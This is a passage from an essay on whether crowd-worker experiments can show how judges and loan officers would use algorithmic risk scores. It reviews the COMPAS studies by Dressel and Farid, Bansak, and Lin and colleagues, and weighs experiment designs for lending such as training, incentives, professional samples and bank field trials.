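Experiments with crowd workers can't establish that a deployed system will do good. In court, accurate scores have not guaranteed good results. Green and Chen cite research from several American jurisdictions in which judges disproportionately overruled recommendations to release defendants, leaving many more people in jail than the scores' supporters had expected. A crowd experiment could have revealed this risk, but not how often real judges would overrule the recommendations. The closest evidence in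 lending comes from trials such as Costello and colleagues' slider experiment, which measured whether real customers paid on time. Even that result concerns the lender's interests, and a customer whose credit limit fell might not consider it a benefit.

### Crowd workers as a benchmark

Lin and colleagues were responding to an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, published in 2018, that used 400 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The workers were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the COMPAS software. When 20 workers judged the same defendant and the majority decided, accuracy was 67%. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), a model using only a defendant's age and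 number of prior convictions could match COMPAS, which uses more than a hundred pieces of information.

Dressel and Farid used crowd workers differently from most of the lending experiments. The workers did not see the software's predictions, and their accuracy was a benchmark for the software. For that purpose, it does not matter whether they resemble judges. If untrained people with a few facts can match an expensive product, its accuracy is unimpressive. But Dressel and Farid went further, writing that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction".

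Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same data and rejected that conclusion. Courts can use a probability to choose between release, supervision and jail, so a yes-or-no accuracy rate leaves out much of the useful information in a model's predictions. Bansak treated the share of workers who predicted a new offence as the crowd's probability, and compared it with two statistical models trained on the same records. The crowd's average squared error was 0.240, significantly worse than either model's and only slightly better than the 0.25 that would result from answering 50% for every defendant.

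The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd. If 20 workers each think a defendant has a 65% chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, making the share of yes votes 100%. If 65% is correct, an answer of 100% has an expected squared error of 0.35, compared with about 0.23 for 65%. The crowd looks overconfident even though each worker's belief was accurate. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the votes as probabilities. The evidence that the models had better plain accuracy was inconclusive. Bansak also did not test COMPAS itself, so the reanalysis supports statistical prediction in general rather than that product.

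Lin and colleagues avoided the voting problem by asking 645 workers for probabilities directly. Under conditions close to the original study's, they reproduced Dressel and Farid's result. On three other sets of predictions, the existing tools and their own models did better than the workers. The workers also gained little from more information. When Lin and colleagues added ten facts about matters such as employment and drug use to one set of records, the half of people that workers rated riskiest included 58% of those who went on to reoffend. The existing risk tool's riskiest half included 74%, and that of a model trained on the same facts included 80%.

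Lin and colleagues argue that immediate feedback made the original experiment unrealistic, since judges may never learn what happened to the people they sentenced. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid replied that judges and probation officers have years of accumulated knowledge that Mechanical Turk workers lack. Feedback might then roughly substitute for experience. Dressel added that accuracy of 65 to 70% is too low for decisions that can put someone in jail.

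Whether feedback can substitute for experience depends on what professionals learn at work. No study in this exchange tested judges, so the results support only the claim that COMPAS did no better than laypeople under one set of conditions. To decide whether a court would be better off without COMPAS, researchers would have to compare it with the court's own judges. Likewise, a credit model that beats crowd workers has not been shown to beat a bank's loan officers.

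### Making the experiments more like the job

Researchers have several ways to narrow the gap between a crowd experiment and a bank.

**Training lay participants** is cheap. Lin and colleagues gave feedback during the experiment, which must have taken a typical participant less than 15 minutes, given average pay of about $25 an hour. The feedback seems to have helped mostly by teaching participants how rarely people reoffend, and Lin and colleagues expect that teaching judges to rank people by risk would be harder. Teaching finance may help more in lending, since Bao and colleagues found that financial literacy, not cognitive ability, explained the difference between professionals and students. But a course can't give participants years of practice. Participants judging old loans can also get feedback on every application, which loan officers never do.

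**Private information**, such as a recorded interview with the applicant, would give participants a real reason to overrule the model, but it is much more expensive to obtain than old loan data. Participants would also receive the answers without having to think of the questions, and knowing what to ask may be part of an officer's skill. If laypeople failed to use the interview, as Lin and colleagues' participants failed to use the ten extra facts, that would be only weak evidence of whether officers could use it.

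Paying for outcomes gives people a reason to make an effort, but it cannot give them skill. Lin and colleagues offered a bonus of up to $5 on top of $1 in base pay and repeatedly told participants how rare violent reoffending was. Without feedback, participants were still right only 60% of the time, when answering "no" for everyone would have been right 89% of the time. On a fixed budget, larger payments also mean smaller samples. With $6,000, researchers can pay 2,000 people $3 each or 200 people $30 each, and the smaller sample makes the margin of error about three times as wide. Even $30 is a much weaker incentive than a loan officer's career, and researchers can hardly charge participants for bad loans.

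**Testing a small group of professionals alongside a large lay group** allows a direct comparison at moderate cost, though researchers have to verify that the professionals are genuine. The smaller group limits the precision. Suppose 100 officers and 2,000 crowd workers each make one decision, and about half of each group follows the model. The difference between the groups has a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. With 20,000 crowd workers, it would still be 5.0. Researchers would make better use of the money by trying out many versions of an interface on the crowd, then testing a few of them on as many officers as they could afford. However, the first round might eliminate a version that only officers would like.

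Both groups must also do the same task. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports one study of experts diagnosing skin disease and another of laypeople playing blackjack, so any difference between experts and laypeople could come from the task. The laypeople were divided into eight groups, some of which saw no explanations from the model. The experts were divided into only two, so their study could not measure what the explanations added.

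A small sample of professionals can still show how people work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) asked 20 professionals to think aloud while analysing data with an AI agent. Experts broke the work into steps and questioned the agent's output, while novices pasted it in and accepted it. This fits the idea that expertise makes people less deferential. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common either habit is, but their comments can reveal reasons for these habits that a count of overrides from 2,000 crowd workers would not show.

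Bank field trials come closest to real lending decisions, but they are slow and require a bank's cooperation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 10% to 9%, a bank needs about 13,500 approved loans in each of two groups, and must then wait for borrowers to repay or default. It needs more loans if it assigns whole branches or officers to each group instead of individual applications. The result may not apply to another bank with different software, bonuses or customers, and banks that agree to a trial may be unusual.

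To learn about rejected applicants as well, the bank could approve a random sample of people it would normally turn down. If it lent £5,000 each to 200 such applicants and 30% defaulted, 60 people would have a debt they could not repay, and the bank would have lent them £300,000 in total.
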